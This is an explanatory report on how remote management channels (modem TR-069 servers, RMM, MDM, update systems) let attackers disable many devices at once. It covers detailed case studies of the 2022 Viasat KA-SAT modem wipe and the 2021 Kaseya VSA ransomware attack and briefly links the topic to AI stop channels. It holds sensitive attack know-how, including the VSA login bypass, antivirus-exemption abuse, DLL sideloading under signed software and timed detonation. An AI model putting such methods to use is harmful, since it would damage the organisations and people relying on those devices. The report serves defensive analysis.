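# Remote management channels as a route for disabling many devices at once, and what this means for AI stop channels

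## What a remote management plane is and why devices obey it

Remote management means configuring, updating, repairing and switching off computers from a distance. Companies do it with laptops and phones, internet providers with their customers' modems, and manufacturers with equipment they have already sold, because sending a technician to every device would cost far too much. The management plane consists of the consoles, servers, accounts and network links that an operator uses for this work. It is separate from the traffic that devices carry for their users. For example, a home modem carries its owner's web pages and video calls, but from time to time it also contacts the provider's server to collect instructions that the owner never sees.

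Administrators issue commands from a console, which is a screen or programming interface. A server stores the commands and distributes them to the devices. A program on each device, called the management agent, receives the commands and carries them out. The reach of a console, account or server is the number of devices it can command. A large reach is meant to save money, but it is also dangerous, because an attacker who takes over a console with a reach of 50,000 devices can command all of them without breaking into each one.

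Between 2020 and 2026, attackers used this route in different ways through SolarWinds' and Kaseya's software, Viasat's satellite network and the management console of the medical technology firm Stryker. These attacks also matter for AI because a stop channel (any way for an operator to halt AI systems remotely) has to be built from much the same parts.

### One command, from console to device

Suppose an employee leaves a company iPhone in a taxi and the IT department decides to erase it. The department can send that command because the phone was set up for remote management when it joined the company's fleet. Apple's *Managing connections* explains that someone first installs an enrolment profile containing the details of the company's management service. The phone then presents an identity certificate, and once the service accepts it, the phone sends back a push token, a string that lets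 the service reach that phone through Apple's notification network.

When an administrator signs in to the console and picks the erase command, the console checks the account and its rights. In Intune, Microsoft's cloud service for managing devices, each role permits a set of actions, and each assignment of a role limits those actions to particular groups of users and devices. A help-desk role might cover one office. Someone with the Intune Administrator role can read and change everything in the service, and Microsoft advises against using that role for daily work.

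If the rights are sufficient, the command goes to the server. Omnissa's *Apple Push Notification Service (APNs)* (2026), part of the manual for a competing management product, describes the next steps. The server queues the command in its database and contacts Apple's push service with the phone's token. Apple's service validates the token and notifies the phone that something is waiting, but does not deliver the command itself. The phone then connects to the management server, which looks up whatever is queued under that phone's identifier and sends it.

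In a patent on the method, reproduced at USPTO.report, the phone compares a string in the push notice with one stored in its management profile and opens a session with the server only if the two match. A certificate in the profile secures that session. The management agent, which is part of the operating system on an iPhone, then performs the command, reports the result and checks for more commands, according to Apple's *Commands and queries*.

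A management command carries more authority than the person holding the phone. According to Apple's *Erase Device*, the server can erase a device immediately, even a locked one, without warning the user. The service needs a specific access right for this, and a Mac must also be under "supervision", Apple's term for stricter control over devices that an organisation owns. According to Apple's *Intro to device management*, the device must also have power, still be enrolled, and be able to reach Apple's push service, and the management service's certificate must not have expired. A phone with a flat battery is therefore safe only until someone charges it, when it connects and collects all the queued commands.

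### Origin, but not purpose

All of these checks concern the source of the command. They confirm that the account has the right role, that the token belongs to this phone, and that the certificate belongs to the service with which the phone enrolled. The phone has no information from which it could work out why the command was sent. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and sends an erase command, the phone receives the same message, from the same server and under the same certificate, as it would if the administrator were protecting a lost phone. Erasing without warning makes sense against a thief, who would otherwise have time to react, but it also gives the rightful user no chance to object.

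The rule is most explicit in TR-069, the standard internet providers use to control their customers' modems. The Broadband Forum's *TR-069 CPE WAN Management Protocol* (2013) requires a modem to accept a request to contact its server from any source that has the correct authentication parameters. The modem may refuse such a request only if too many arrive or if it is already in a session.

A captured console therefore looks legitimate to the device, and often to security software too. The *JCDC Remote Monitoring & Management Cyber Defense Plan* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that remote access software does not always trigger security tools. It calls attacks that rely on tools already on the victim's network "living off the land". After the March 2026 attack on Stryker, the company reported no indication of ransomware or malware, according to the American Hospital Association's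 *CISA urges organizations to harden endpoint management systems following Stryker cyberattack*. A malware scanner may therefore have had little to find. CISA (2026) responded with advice on defending against activity that "misuses legitimate endpoint management software".

### Four common forms, and who holds the console

**Modem management.** The Broadband Forum, an industry body, first issued TR-069 in 2004 for communication between a provider's "auto-configuration server" and the equipment in subscribers' homes. The modem opens every session. It does so when someone installs it, when it powers up, and at set intervals, such as once a day. To start a session sooner, the server sends a connection request, and the modem must try to open one within 30 seconds. The request contains no instructions, and the modem contacts the server address it has stored, whoever sent the request. This is a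 sensible precaution, but the Broadband Forum acknowledges that the security of the whole protocol depends on that stored address. During a session, the server can change settings (including the stored address), reboot the modem or have it download new firmware, the built-in software that runs it. The server can select modems by maker, model or software version. UNH-IOL's *Certifying Security* (2014), from a testing laboratory at the University of New Hampshire, mentions that a provider can roll out new software in the middle of the night while subscribers sleep. The internet provider, or a contractor that runs the network for it, controls the server. OpenWrt's *TR-069 / CWMP* says that a successor standard, TR-369, now exists.

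IT firms install **remote monitoring and management (RMM)** software on their customers' computers to monitor and administer them "unattended", with nobody at the keyboard. By CISA's definition, unattended work includes changing a computer's security configuration, installed applications and local accounts, which is nearly all the access an intruder could want. The typical user is a managed service provider (MSP), a firm that runs IT for other organisations. CISA cites a 2022 report that about 90% of small and medium-sized US businesses rely on one. An MSP's customers have the RMM vendor's management agent on their machines, though they may never have heard of the vendor. The MSP controls these agents from a console on its own server or in the vendor's cloud, and one console commonly reaches into many separate companies.

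**Mobile device management (MDM)** covers laptops as well as phones, and the erased iPhone is an example of it. Apple's commands include erasing a device, locking it, shutting it down, clearing its passcode and installing applications. Microsoft lets an Intune administrator wipe up to 100 devices in one action, and gives the example of a school that resets its pupils' machines at the end of the year. An administrator with more devices can run another batch. If a device has several commands pending and one is a wipe, it carries out the wipe and ignores the rest. An organisation can prevent users from removing the management profile on devices that it owns and enrols automatically. The customer's own IT staff control the console, but it usually runs in a vendor's cloud, inside a tenant, which is one customer's separate area of the shared service.

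**Software update channels.** The vendor keeps control after the sale by publishing new software versions, which devices download and install either automatically or after an administrator agrees. The usual safeguard is a digital signature. The vendor signs the file with a secret key, and the device installs it only if the signature passes a check with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file came from whoever controls the key and hasn't been altered since, but not that its code is safe. Attackers who insert their code before the signing, as they did at SolarWinds, therefore get the vendor's signature on it. Reversemode's *VIASAT incident*, a security researcher's analysis of software taken from Viasat modems, found that the signature check on new firmware depended on how the operator had configured the modem. Without that check, the modem relied on a checksum, which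 catches transmission errors but which anyone can recompute for their own file. A separate function let the management server install and run programs without a signature check.

In most of these incidents, the compromised systems were run by someone other than the vendor. SolarWinds did lose control of its own software production. But Kaseya only wrote the RMM product, and the servers that attackers used against small businesses belonged to MSPs. Viasat pointed to Skylogic, the company whose ground infrastructure served the modems, and Stryker's attackers worked in Stryker's own Microsoft environment. Whoever controlled the console was in a position to protect it, so better security at the vendor would have done little for a customer whose own administrator lost a password.

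### An early warning

In August 2014 Shahar Tal, a researcher at the security company Check Point, gave a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference on attacking internet providers through their TR-069 servers. Earlier research on home routers had mostly looked for flaws in individual models. Tal's abstract, preserved in InfoconDB's *I Hunt TR-069 Admins*, described the servers as "by design, in complete control of entire fleets" of devices in people's homes.

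Tal found the servers poorly defended. The 2013 standard recommends encryption between modem and server but does not require it, and Tal reported in *I hunt TR-069 admins*, the slides from a later version of the talk, that 81% of the servers used unencrypted connections. According to TechCentral.ie's *DefCon hears ISPs' home routers can be compromised online* (2014), some modems that did encrypt would accept a certificate that the server had issued to itself, so an attacker who intercepted the connection could pose as the provider. Tal's group also examined two open-source server packages and within two or three days had found a way to run their own code on each. In a test at one provider, done with its permission, they confirmed that they could take over more than 500,000 devices.

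Tal's group had examined only a handful of products, and he told his audience that he was extrapolating from a 100% success rate on them. The figures are also twelve years old. But the half-million devices at a single provider did not depend on extrapolation, and neither did his question of who may run code on a device at any time, over the internet, without notice or approval. He said he might trust the heavily protected update servers of Apple, Microsoft or Google to do this, but was less sure about a local provider's installation.

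### Disabling, hijacking and spying

According to Tal, an attacker could use a provider's server to read out passwords and device names, send a household's traffic through a tunnel the attacker controls, and load new firmware, among other things. MITRE, the non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of attack methods, writes in its entry on software deployment tools that access to such a system may let an adversary run code on every connected machine. An older version of the entry, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1072 Software Deployment Tools*, lists similarly varied uses for that access: moving to other systems, gathering information, or causing an effect such as wiping every hard drive.

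An attacker who captures a management console can use it to disable devices, hijack them or spy through them, and these aims leave different traces and call for different defences. Disabling stops the device from working for its owner, through a wipe, a lock, ruined firmware or encryption for ransom, as in the Viasat, Stryker and Kaseya attacks. It takes one command, and the victims notice almost at once. A hijacked device keeps running but does the attacker's work. TechCentral.ie's report mentions home routers that criminals had already turned to mining cryptocurrency and to click fraud. A device used for spying works normally but leaks information, and the spy tries to stay unnoticed for as long as possible, as the attackers behind the SolarWinds updates did for months. An intruder who has been spying can switch to disabling at any time, and the operator can't tell from the access alone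 which the intruder will do.

### Why operators keep the powers

Operators need the dangerous commands, so they can't simply remove them. Microsoft gives the examples of a stolen laptop with company data on it, a machine that has to be restarted from another city, and a malware alert that calls for an immediate scan. The need is even stronger for modems. Hardly any household updates its own modem, so a provider that gave up remote updates would leave known security holes open in nearly all of its customers' modems.

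Removing individual commands, such as "wipe", would not achieve much either, because a management agent that can install software with full privileges can destroy a device without them. The only way to prevent this is to give up remote installation, and with it patching. Recovery often depends on the same powers. Reversemode found an emergency function named "Lifeline" in the Viasat modems, meant to deliver new firmware to a whole group of modems at once when everything else had failed. Removing all such functions makes a fleet safer from attacks through its operator's console, but much harder to repair after an attack by another route.

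Most subscribers could not switch TR-069 off, as TechCentral.ie reported, and putting a second router behind the provider's would remove only some of the risk. Tal considered the protocol dangerous when unprotected, but he did not want it abolished. He advised providers to put their management servers on separate, restricted parts of the network that strangers on the internet could not reach.

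## How the Viasat KA-SAT modems were wiped through the operator's own network

KA-SAT is a satellite that supplies broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East, often to rural customers who can't get fibre. In February 2022 the American company Viasat owned it, but the Italian company Skylogic ran the consumer network on the ground. On the night Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers gained access to a management centre in Turin and used its servers to wipe tens of thousands of customers' modems, without interfering with the satellite.

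The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, or about a third to two-fifths, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. The figures come from Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, who spoke at the Black Hat conference in August 2023 alongside Kristina Walter of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Much of what is publicly known about the attack comes from that talk and another that Colaluca gave at DEF CON the next day. Viasat's written report of 30 March 2022 is shorter, and some points in it are hard to reconcile with what the company said later.

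### Twelve hours from login to outage

The attackers began by trying to log in to a VPN, which lets administrators enter a company's network from the internet. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, another account of the Black Hat talk, puts the first attempts at 5 p.m. local time on 23 February and reports that several failed before one succeeded. CyberScoop gives the time as about 6 p.m., which may be the same moment in Ukrainian time, and reports that the attackers found a working credential only hours later.

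Once inside, the attackers reached management servers that showed, among other things, how many modems were online. A few hours later they got into another server, used to send software to the modems. *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (Slowik, 2024) dates this part of the intrusion to around midnight. Over the next three to four hours, the attackers sent out a wiper, a program meant to destroy the modems' data.

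The security company SentinelOne named the wiper AcidRain. *AcidRain*, by SentinelOne researchers Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen, describes how it works. The program first deletes files if it has full privileges on the device. It then tries every name that a storage chip or memory card might have on a device of this kind, overwrites whatever it finds, and restarts the modem, which no longer has any software to start from. This method is crude, because someone who knew the modem well could have targeted the right chip directly. The researchers suggest that the attackers either did not know the modem's software or wanted a tool they could reuse on other equipment.

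According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), staff noticed malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, and the number of modems online began to fall slowly. At about 04:15, about twelve hours after the first login attempt, much larger numbers started to disappear across Europe. The losses continued for about 45 minutes and included most of the active modems in Ukraine. The lost modems did not try to reconnect.

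The attackers could work that fast because the operator had already built most of what they needed. Colaluca said they had partly relied on tools already in place "without having to do much on their own". He thought "a little bit more hygiene" and a few extra measures could probably have prevented this part of the attack.

Viasat has given two descriptions of how the attackers got through the VPN. In 2022 it blamed "a misconfiguration in a VPN appliance". In 2023 Colaluca said the attackers had a working credential, but the company still did not know how they had gained access. They had not used a default password or a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker), and Viasat had considered whether an insider was involved. Slowik mentions single-factor authentication on the VPN, meaning a password alone was enough. Both descriptions are true if by "misconfiguration" Viasat meant the missing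 second factor, but it did not specify.

Skylogic used Fortinet VPN equipment, and criminals had exploited flaws in Fortinet products in 2021. Ruben Santamarta, whose Reversemode analysis covered Viasat's modem software, speculated at the time that they might have collected valid passwords that way. This explanation fits the later news of a working credential, but an ordinary phishing email would fit it too.

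### The floods that kept modems offline

A modem joining the network has to request an address from a server. While the wiper was spreading, modems and other customer equipment in Ukraine, properly logged in but under the attackers' control, flooded this server with requests. CyberScoop reports that it received more than 100,000 in five minutes. The server couldn't keep up, so modems that lost their connection could not rejoin the network. Viasat and Skylogic staff forced the modems sending the requests offline, but others took their place.

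When Viasat found a way to stop the flood, the attackers began sending forged messages that caused the server to disconnect one chosen modem at a time. Slowik describes three versions of this attack and notes that the attackers switched between them in response to the defenders' countermeasures. They had to understand the network well to do this, though they needed to know hardly anything about the modem to wipe it. The network attacks continued "with intensity for many weeks", according to the abstract of *Defending KA-SAT* (Colaluca, 2023). Viasat believes the attackers were targeting particular terminals but, according to CyberScoop, has not been able to determine exactly which.

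The evidence for the floods comes only from Viasat, which presented details of the traffic in public in 2023. Nine months after the attack, Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told the journalist Andrea Valentino that there was "absolutely no empirical evidence" for the floods, because a wiped modem cannot send anything. His objection does not really apply to the traffic Viasat had described, which came from several modems that were still working.

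Santamarta suspected that the floods were a diversion to keep Skylogic's engineers busy while the wiper was sent to the modems. A diversion would explain the floods in the first few hours better than those in the following weeks. Slowik thinks it more likely that at least two teams attacked without coordinating, perhaps under the same command. One entered through the management centre and the other through customers' equipment, and their methods were very different. The floods may even have kept the wiper from reaching some modems, since a modem that had already lost its connection could not receive it.

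It is unknown how the attackers gained control of the customers' equipment. Slowik considers it plausible that they had infected home routers or similar devices beforehand and directed them as a group, but has no direct evidence.

### Which command ran the wiper

Viasat wrote in its 2022 report that the attackers used their access to "execute legitimate, targeted management commands" on many modems simultaneously. These commands overwrote key data in flash memory, which stores a modem's software when the power is off. Viasat found no tampering with its software images and no evidence that the attackers used its normal update process.

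A day later Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen called this account "somewhat plausible but incomplete". They could not see how a legitimate command would ruin a modem, and thought it more likely that the attackers had used the management system to push out a destructive program. Their candidate was a file called "ukrop", which someone in Italy had uploaded on 15 March to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program filled memory with a sequence of descending numbers, and the memory of an attacked modem contained the same pattern.

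Viasat then confirmed to journalists that this was the program and that the attackers had run it with a legitimate management command. The two accounts were compatible, but Viasat had described the command and not the program. According to Colaluca's abstract, Viasat had known since the first 36 hours that a distinctive pattern had overwritten the modems' memory.

To find out which command had disabled the modems, Santamarta obtained one that had been attacked and one that still worked, and copied the memory of both. He then studied the working modem's software for ways an operator's server could have done the damage, and considered three. The first was a low-level protocol that manages the modem's connection to the satellite network. To abuse it, the attackers would have needed deeper access to the ground stations, and Santamarta reasoned that with such access they could have limited the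 damage to Ukraine. The second was SNMP, a common protocol for monitoring network equipment, but the modem's version seemed to lack the necessary functions.

That left TR-069 and the modem's function for installing unsigned programs. If the attackers used that function, they installed their own program with a legitimate command and left Viasat's software images untouched, as Viasat reported. Santamarta stressed that he was not claiming they had used it. His case for ruling out the first protocol is also weaker than his case for ruling out the second, because it assumes that the attackers cared about sparing the rest of Europe, and they may not have.

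The Black Hat talk seemed to conflict with Viasat's earlier denial. According to The Record, the attackers delivered the wiper from a server used for software updates. Slowik calls it a file-transfer server in one passage, and in another writes that the attackers had compromised the update mechanism. Viasat's denial concerned "standard" distribution processes "involved in normal network operations". An update server might also carry other files, and a rarely used installation function would arguably fall outside that wording, but this is a guess at what Viasat meant.

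A strictly enforced signature check on firmware could have stopped the wiper if the attackers sent it as a firmware update. It would have made no difference if they used the separate installation function, because the modem would never have applied the check.

### Intact hardware, missing software

Viasat and government officials also disagreed about how badly the modems were damaged. Viasat called them "not permanently unusable" and said that a factory reset would restore them fully. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Reuters that the modems "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out", as quoted in Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* attributes to Viasat a statement that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired".

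Two Viasat officials told Air Force Magazine in March 2022 that the modems' electronics were sound and that new software would revive every one. Viasat normally sent such updates over the satellite link, but the attack had destroyed the software that many of the modems needed to connect to the satellite. Some modems recovered over the air. Others needed a technician's visit or a replacement, and a replacement was often easier to arrange.

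By 30 March Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. It sold the service wholesale through distributors in each country, so it could not send the modems directly to customers. Some distributors passed them on at once, but others, held up by the pandemic or other problems, still had them in their warehouses.

### One owner, another operator

Viasat bought the KA-SAT satellite and its wholesale broadband business from the French company Eutelsat in April 2021. At the time of the attack, Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary, still ran the ground network under a transition agreement that both sides expected to end later in 2022. Viasat therefore did not control the gateway through which the attackers entered. Falco and others wondered whether the attackers chose Viasat for that reason, but nobody has shown that they did.

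Every wiped modem belonged to a single consumer partition, a separately run part of the network whose modems carried the brand name Tooway. Viasat's aviation and government customers on the same satellite kept their service, as did customers who had bought KA-SAT broadband directly from Viasat and all users of Viasat's other networks.

Viasat's officials told Air Force Magazine that their security controls had kept the government customers safe and that the same attack would not have worked on the networks Viasat operated itself. That may be true, but the attackers did not test this on any network that Viasat has described. A simpler explanation is that Viasat managed the aviation and government users directly, so the Turin servers probably could not command their modems, whatever the quality of the controls.

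The barriers inside the partition were weak, and the attackers got from the VPN to the servers that commanded the modems within hours. Santamarta told Valentino that a single point of access should not be enough to compromise an entire network. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) likewise conclude that users who had passed the VPN probably faced too few further checks, and add that each additional company with access to the network made a security weakness more likely.

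It is harder to say why so many modems survived. Viasat has not published the size of the partition, so outsiders cannot tell what share of it the attackers reached. Some modems may have been switched off. One owner told Santamarta that his modem had failed at around 9 a.m. Central European time, hours after the main drop. Perhaps the wiper was still being sent to modems as they came online that morning, though Santamarta says he could not explain the delay.

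The long chain of sellers also meant that Viasat did not know who depended on the modems. Some Ukrainian military units had bought ordinary commercial service from distributors. Viasat's statement that the attack spared its government customers is therefore accurate only for those it knew about. Colaluca said the company had also not known that a large wind farm was on the network.

### Wind turbines and soldiers

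The wind farm customer was Enercon, a German manufacturer that monitors and services its turbines remotely. The attack cut its link to 5,800 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Enercon said the turbines were in central Europe, though news reports usually place them all in Germany.

The turbines kept turning, and Enercon said in a statement carried by Evwind that they had switched to automatic operation and lost only the connection to its service department. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that grid operators had their own access and could still reduce a turbine's output if the grid required it. Slowik nevertheless calls the loss of monitoring "simply unacceptable" for critical infrastructure. Turbine owners had to notice and report faults that Enercon would normally have seen remotely.

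Enercon reconnected the turbines farm by farm, replacing modems or switching to the mobile phone network. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* records 677 wind farms back online. By 19 April, 1,217 farms and more than 95% of the turbines had been reconnected. Many farms had no backup link, which Enercon named as a key difficulty, so it began assembling mobile-network kits to provide one.

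The attack was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control during the invasion, according to *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (Blinken, 2022). The turbines were almost certainly not the target. Whether the attack succeeded is disputed. In March 2022 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke of "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", and journalists took him to mean the army's communications.

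Some months later he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the army mainly used landlines, with satellite links only as a backup, and that coordination had continued. Readers of Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* objected that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once the Russians jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it did not have enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that the mobile networks had kept working.

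Zhora had good reason to play down a wartime loss, but Kerttunen and colleagues, working from public reports, also judge that the military effect was limited. They note that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connections within two days. The attack succeeded technically but seems to have gained the attackers little on the battlefield.

### Attribution

On 10 May 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, among others, blamed Russia for the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered Russian responsibility "almost certain". The governments did not publish their intelligence, but the timing also suggests Russian responsibility. According to the British and EU statements, the attack began about an hour before the invasion. In Slowik's timeline, the first floods came some ten minutes after Vladimir Putin announced his "special military operation". The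 two accounts differ in what they count as the start of the war, but in both, the attackers had been trying passwords in Turin the previous afternoon.

As The Record noted at the time, the American, British and EU statements blamed Russia but named no particular military or intelligence unit, although Estonia named the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) of the GRU includes Viasat among the destructive operations of the war, but its lists of known attacks by three GRU units do not include it.

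Researchers have gone further and suspect Sandworm, the GRU unit that cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, largely because of similarities in code. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen compared AcidRain with a destructive module of VPNFilter, earlier router malware that US agencies attribute to Sandworm. The two files were 55% similar in an automated comparison, and both erase flash memory in the same way. However, much of the shared code comes from a standard library that any programmer might use, and AcidRain is the sloppier of the two. Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen had only medium confidence in the connection.

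The case became somewhat stronger in 2024, when analysts found AcidPour, a close relative of AcidRain. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it to a group connected with Sandworm, and on that basis Slowik attributes the wiper to Sandworm. He found no evidence linking the floods to any particular group. AcidPour can damage a wider range of Linux devices than AcidRain, including storage systems. It surfaced around the time a group calling itself Solntsepek claimed to have disrupted Ukrainian telecommunications companies, but nobody has confirmed that the attackers used it there.

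## How ransomware spread through Kaseya's management servers

The Viasat attackers broke into one operator's servers. Nearly eight months earlier, on 2 July 2021, criminals broke into the servers of 50 to 60 operators through a flaw in VSA, a popular RMM product made by the American company Kaseya. Most of the victims were small businesses whose MSPs used VSA.

The flaw gave the attackers control of VSA servers that MSPs ran themselves, and each server could command the computers of that MSP's clients. If Kaseya's upper figures of 60 customers and 1,500 client businesses are right, each server break-in let the attackers reach about 25 businesses on average without breaking into them separately.

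The attack could have reached many more businesses. Huntress, a security company that works with MSPs, reported in *The Hunt to Find Origins of Kaseya's VSA Mass Ransomware Incident* that Kaseya had roughly 35,000 customers, about 17,000 of them MSPs. Kaseya (2021) estimated that its customers managed 800,000 to a million small businesses, such as dentists' offices, accountants and restaurants. Some customers used a version of VSA that Kaseya hosted in its own cloud, and others installed VSA on their own servers. All the known victims depended on self-hosted servers.

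The attackers were affiliates of REvil, a group that developed ransomware (software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key) and paid partners to carry out attacks with it. *Independence Day* (2021), an analysis of the malware by the security company Sophos, mentions an earlier attack on MSPs' customers, a 2019 outbreak that hit more than 20 local governments in Texas and was later attributed to REvil.

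### From a download page to a fake hot-fix

The attackers first got in through a page on the VSA server where people could download the management agent for a new computer. Because of a mistake in its login check, the page logged in any visitor who supplied the identifier of an enrolled device and left out the password. One MSP told Huntress that it had switched on two-factor authentication for every account, but this did not help because the attackers never went through the normal login.

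The attackers then uploaded two files to the server. One contained the ransomware in encoded form. According to Huntress's running log of the investigation (2021), the other was named as a screenshot but contained code for ending users' sessions and deleting the web server's logs. A flaw in another page let the attackers run their own commands on the server.

After that, the attackers could use VSA much as an MSP does. An MSP can write a "procedure", a series of commands, and have the server send it to its clients' computers. The attackers wrote one called "Kaseya VSA Agent Hot-fix", as if it were an urgent repair, and sent it to the clients' Windows computers. Huntress also saw signs that they disabled administrators' VSA accounts moments before the ransomware went out. An MSP that noticed something wrong might therefore have been unable to stop the attack from its own console.

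The fake hot-fix came from the MSP's server, not from Kaseya, so checking the integrity of Kaseya's software releases would not have stopped it. In its incident report, quoted by TechTarget, Kaseya said that the attackers had used VSA's standard functions and that it had found no evidence that they had altered VSA's code. Press reports and security companies often called the hot-fix a malicious Kaseya update, which is a little misleading.

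### How it got past antivirus software

On each computer, the management agent saved the encoded file in its working folder. Kaseya required customers to exempt this folder, and the one containing the agent itself, from antivirus scanning. Unattended RMM work can look like malware, so the exemptions presumably prevented false alarms, but they also made antivirus software ignore whatever the agent ran from those folders.

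The procedure next tried to turn off most of the protections in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. It then decoded the file into a dropper, a program that installs other malware, and started it. The dropper ran with the management agent's system-level privileges because the agent had launched it. It also had a valid digital signature in the name of PB03 Transport Ltd. Sophos had seen the signing certificate only on REvil malware and suspected that the criminals had stolen it or obtained it by fraud.

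To run the ransomware undetected, the dropper installed a genuine but outdated part of Defender, which Microsoft had signed in 2014, along with a malicious file that had the same name as a component the old program needed. The program loaded the malicious file, so the encryption ran inside software signed by Microsoft.

The exemptions helped the dropper get onto the machines, but they did not guarantee that the encryption would succeed. According to Sophos, several antivirus products recognised the ransomware, and Sophos's own protection against mass encryption also covered exempted folders. Sophos has a commercial interest in this account because it sells that protection, but the account suggests that a client could survive the compromise of its MSP's server if some of its defences did not trust the management agent.

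### Why the encryption started everywhere at 12:30

The computers waited after receiving the procedure before they began encrypting. On one that Sophos examined, the delay was 5,693 seconds, or about 95 minutes. The delay varied between victims, and Sophos believed it was random.

Huntress found the real rule for the delay in databases that affected MSPs had shared. The procedure calculated the time remaining until 12:30 p.m. on the US East Coast and made the computer wait that long. A computer that received the procedure at 10:55 would wait the 95 minutes that Sophos saw, while one that received it at 11:07 would wait 83 minutes, which matches a sample in Huntress's log. Any computer that received it after 12:30 would wait one second.

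The attackers did not explain the delay, but if each computer had started encrypting immediately, the first victims would have raised the alarm while the procedure was still going out to others. Cisco Talos (2021), Cisco's security research arm, recorded the first suspicious command on a client's computer just before 10:31 and the first detections of the ransomware shortly after 12:30. This gave the attackers about two hours to distribute it. They had also chosen the Friday before the Fourth of July weekend, when many American IT staff were away or about to leave.

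### How many victims there were

On 5 July Kaseya said the attackers had breached about 50 of its customers and 800 to 1,500 of their client businesses. It soon revised this to "fewer than 60" customers and "fewer than 1,500 downstream businesses", as quoted by Rapid7 (2021). The figure for downstream businesses may be too low, because Huntress was tracking only about 30 MSPs, and attackers had already encrypted the data of well over 1,000 businesses through those. *DIVD gives full disclosure in Kaseya case* (Sterk, 2022) later put the total at more than 1,500.

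REvil claimed to have infected more than a million devices, which looks like an exaggeration. With 1,500 victims, that would be nearly 700 devices per business, and Kaseya said that many of its customers' clients had fewer than 30 employees, though some victims were much larger. REvil also had a reason to exaggerate, since it was asking $70 million in bitcoin for a key that would unlock every victim's files.

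Individual victims could also pay for their own key. The price for most was $45,000, rising to $90,000 after a week. Demands differed between victims, and both Sophos and Cisco Talos inferred that the attackers had looked through the VSA servers to see whose computers they were about to encrypt.

In other ways the attack was less thorough than usual. Neither company saw evidence of data theft, so the attackers could not threaten to publish stolen files, and the ransomware did not delete the backup copies that Windows keeps on the same machine.

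The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that the attack hit businesses in at least 17 countries. Most of Coop's 800 Swedish supermarkets closed for the weekend because their cash registers stopped working. The attack also reportedly knocked more than 100 kindergartens in New Zealand offline.

Kaseya obtained a universal decryption key about three weeks after the attack and said it had not paid a ransom. In 2024 a US court sentenced Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian REvil affiliate, to more than 13 years in prison for ransomware attacks including this one.

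### Why there weren't more

Huntress was surprised that the attackers had hit so few MSPs. Sixty out of 17,000 is about a third of one percent, but many of the 17,000 did not have a vulnerable server that anyone could reach over the internet. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a group of volunteer security researchers, counted just over 2,200 reachable VSA servers around the time of the attack. Sixty would still be less than 3% of those.

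Huntress thought the answer might lie in the device identifiers. To log in to a server, the attackers needed an identifier that was valid on that particular server, and its logs showed no failed attempts. Huntress considered five ways in which they could have obtained one:

- They guessed it. Huntress thought this unlikely, since the identifier was a random string of 15 characters and the attackers got it right the first time.
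- They enrolled a device of their own and used its identifier. In one set of logs, an unfamiliar device had registered at about 1 a.m. on the day of the attack, and someone had later deleted it from the database.
- They copied it from a client's computer that they had already broken into. That would be slow work and would explain the small number of victims, but Huntress found no evidence of it.
- They used another flaw, perhaps well before the attack, to make the server reveal it.
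- They found it in data stolen from Kaseya or its customers in earlier incidents.

The strongest evidence is for a newly enrolled device. DIVD's *CVE-2021-30116*, which describes the login flaw, explains that the download page for the management agent was available by default and that installing the agent produced a file containing a device identifier, so anyone who could reach the page could get an identifier. But Huntress noticed that this explanation makes the small number of victims harder to understand, because the same method should have worked on many more servers. Some MSPs may have closed the page, but probably not 97% of them.

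The attackers may have chosen to stop there. Huntress wondered whether the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, two months earlier had made them fear that a bigger attack would provoke the government. But they demanded $70 million and boasted about a million devices, which seems inconsistent with such caution. Or earlier repairs may have slowed them down. Sterk writes that REvil could have attacked more efficiently using one of the flaws that DIVD had found and Kaseya fixed that spring. Huntress concluded that it did not know, and nothing published since has settled the question.

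### Three months' warning

Kaseya had known about the login flaw since 6 April, when DIVD told it in confidence about seven vulnerabilities in VSA that DIVD researcher Wietse Boonstra had found. Kaseya released patches for four of them in April and May, according to the institute's record of the case, *DIVD-2021-00011* (Oudshoorn, 2021). It fixed the login flaw in its hosted service on 26 June, 81 days after the report, but had not yet released the fix for self-hosted servers when REvil attacked six days later. It released the patch for those servers on 11 July.

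Kaseya could repair the hosted service itself. For the self-hosted version, it had to give thousands of customers a patch and wait for them to install it. Kaseya may have had good reasons to try the fix on the hosted service first, but during those six days only the customers who ran their own servers were still exposed, and they had not been told.

DIVD had considered telling Kaseya's customers what it had found. *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (Breedijk, 2021), written by the head of DIVD's response team, compares the problem to discovering that an expensive car can be opened and started by kicking its bumper. If all the owners are told, thieves will soon hear about it too. Telling only the manufacturer gives it a chance to recall the cars before that happens. DIVD therefore told only Kaseya, and in June also gave it a list of the VSA servers it had found on the internet.

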